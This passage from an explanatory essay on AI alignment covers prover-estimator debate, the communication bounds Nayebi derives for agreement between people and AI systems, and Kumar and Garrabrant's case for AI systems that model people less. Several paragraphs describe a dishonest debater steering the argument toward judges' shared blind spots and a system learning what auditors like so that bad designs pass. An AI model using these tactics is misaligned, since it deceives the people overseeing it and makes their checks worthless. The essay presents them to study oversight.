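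In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to find the mistake. The prover then picks an estimate it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If an argument has a hundred steps and neither side can tell which one is wrong, the estimator can give each a probability of 99 per cent, and the prover can't show that any particular estimate is mistaken. Under certain assumptions, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

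The main assumption is stability: small errors in the probability estimates must not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs a hundred independent steps to be true is unstable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the probability that all of them are true to about 37 per cent. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that tolerates small errors, such as one with several independent lines of evidence. Some true claims may have no such argument, and nobody knows how common these claims are among the questions people would want to settle by debate.

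All three versions need the judge to answer the last, small question correctly often enough. Random mistakes are manageable. If each judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine judges is wrong less than once in a thousand cases. Shared mistakes are worse, because a debater can steer the argument towards them. Suppose judges check almost every kind of step correctly but consistently misread one rare kind. A dishonest debater who knows this can arrange its false statements so that the disagreement comes down to a step of that kind, and the judges' high average accuracy then doesn't help. Nayebi lists the need for correct and unbiased human judgement as a limit on debate.

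Modelling a person only as a judge with limited time, rather than in detail, removes many assumptions about what people want and how they choose, but it still requires an assumption about which short questions they answer correctly. That assumption is easier to test than a theory of someone's preferences, because researchers can give judges thousands of short questions with known answers and train a debater to find the ones they get wrong. The test is weaker for questions about values, which may have no known answers.

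### How much communication agreement takes

A debate settles one question at a time, while Nayebi asks how many messages people and AI systems would have to exchange to agree about every task they share, even if all of them were honest and wanted to agree. Each task has a set of possible situations and a function that gives every situation a value between 0 and 1, such as how good it would be for the people involved. The parties start with different beliefs about which situation they are in. A message could be the speaker's current estimate of the value, and the listener can then rule out situations in which the speaker would have said something else.

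| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | Number of tasks on which the parties have to agree |
| N | Number of parties, counting both people and AI systems |
| D | Number of possible situations in the largest task |
| ε | How far apart two parties' estimates of the value may remain |
| δ | Acceptable probability of failing to agree |

Nayebi proves that fully rational parties with unlimited computing power can agree after a number of messages that is at most proportional to

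M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²).

For one person, one AI system and one task, the number of messages is proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible situations, ε is how far their estimates may differ and δ is the chance of failure they accept. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 5 per cent, the second term is 40,000, so a thousand possible situations would add little to the total. If fifty yes-or-no variables describe the situation, D is about 10¹⁵. Ignoring constant factors, the exchange could then take some 36 million years at one message a second.

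Much of this communication is needed because the parties start with different beliefs. Aaronson showed earlier that two parties with the same prior need a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²), which is 2,000 in the example, regardless of how many situations there are. Nayebi thinks it is unrealistic to assume that an AI system will share a prior with everyone it works with, since even two people rarely share one.

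The formula is an upper bound, so a better method might need far fewer messages. Nayebi's lower bound is stronger evidence of a real barrier because it applies to every method. It implies that an exponentially large number of tasks or parties requires a correspondingly large amount of communication, even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. For example, if the tasks are unrelated, agreeing on one doesn't help with the others. A couple who have agreed on dinner still have to discuss where to go on holiday, and a million unrelated questions need a million discussions.

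Nayebi finds that parties with limited computing power and noisy messages can still reach agreement, but that the time his method takes grows exponentially with the number of situations, tasks and parties. The lower bound for ideal parties comes from how much they would have to tell one another, not from a shortage of computation, so it is closer to an information limit.

The lower bound concerns the hardest collections of tasks. Most people's wants are related to one another, so an AI system that knows some of them can skip many questions about the rest. Nayebi also looks for conditions that make agreement more feasible, such as ways to avoid an explosion in the number of situations. An overseer doesn't have to agree with an AI system about everything. Someone who lets an assistant book train tickets needs to agree with it about times, prices and perhaps which stations to avoid. The lower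 bound is a good reason to restrict an AI system's tasks, but it gives little reason to expect misunderstandings in a task as narrow as booking trains.

### Systems that model people less

In a post, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argue that it may be safer for very capable AI systems to know less about people. Their main example is a system that designs a public transport network for a new city. Its builders test it on imaginary cities, and the designs look sensible and come with persuasive arguments. The builders must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

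Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI system's transport design more if the system had no human model. If the system models only transport, its design probably looks good because it is good. If it also models what people approve of, the design could instead look good because it appeals to the people judging it. They compare this to an exam, which is a better test of what a student knows if she has studied the subject rather than past papers.

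Audits can become uninformative when a system learns what its auditors like. Suppose two systems each produce good designs 30 per cent of the time, and auditors approve 90 per cent of the good ones. The first system knows nothing about the auditors, who approve 20 per cent of its bad designs. The second has learned what they like, so they approve 90 per cent of its bad designs too. An approved design is then good 66 per cent of the time if it came from the first system, but only 30 per cent of the time if it came from the second, which is the same rate as without an audit.

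Even without a human model in the system, builders who reject bad-looking designs and adjust the system until its designs pass may end up with a version that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system, not every time the system searches for a design.

Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is about programming errors. If a mistake reverses the sign of a system's objective, a system meant to solve puzzles will be bad at puzzles, but one meant to satisfy human preferences will work against them, with detailed knowledge of what they are. A human model would also help a faulty system predict which mistakes its overseers will make. Other people could try to control such a system by threatening what it values. Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two speculative worries. A sufficiently detailed model of a person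 might itself be able to suffer, and because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them may develop parts that pursue goals of their own.

One objection to avoiding human models is that human judgement has to enter somewhere, and Kumar and Garrabrant develop much of this objection themselves. A transport network is for people, so its designer has to know when they travel and how far they will walk. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever wrote them. If a system knows nothing about what people want, they have to specify its task completely, and they tend to leave out things they care about. Even when a system solves a well-defined task such as proving theorems, someone still has to work out how to use the solution to improve people's lives. AI systems with human models may also perform better, which would put developers who avoid such models at a disadvantage.

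The reply is a strong argument against banning human models completely, but a weaker one against using them sparingly. A transport-planning system needs data on how far people will walk, which a table of distances can supply, but not on which charts impress a city council. These two kinds of information are hard to separate in a language model, which learns both from the same text. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop a human model than one trained on human writing and video.

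They count debate among the methods with human modelling built in, since its debaters learn to win over a human judge. They also suggest that some technical results from such methods would still be useful if an independent algorithm replaced the human feedback. In a debate about mathematics, for example, a proof checker could replace the judge. It has no human blind spots for debaters to learn, but it can judge only claims that somebody has already stated precisely.
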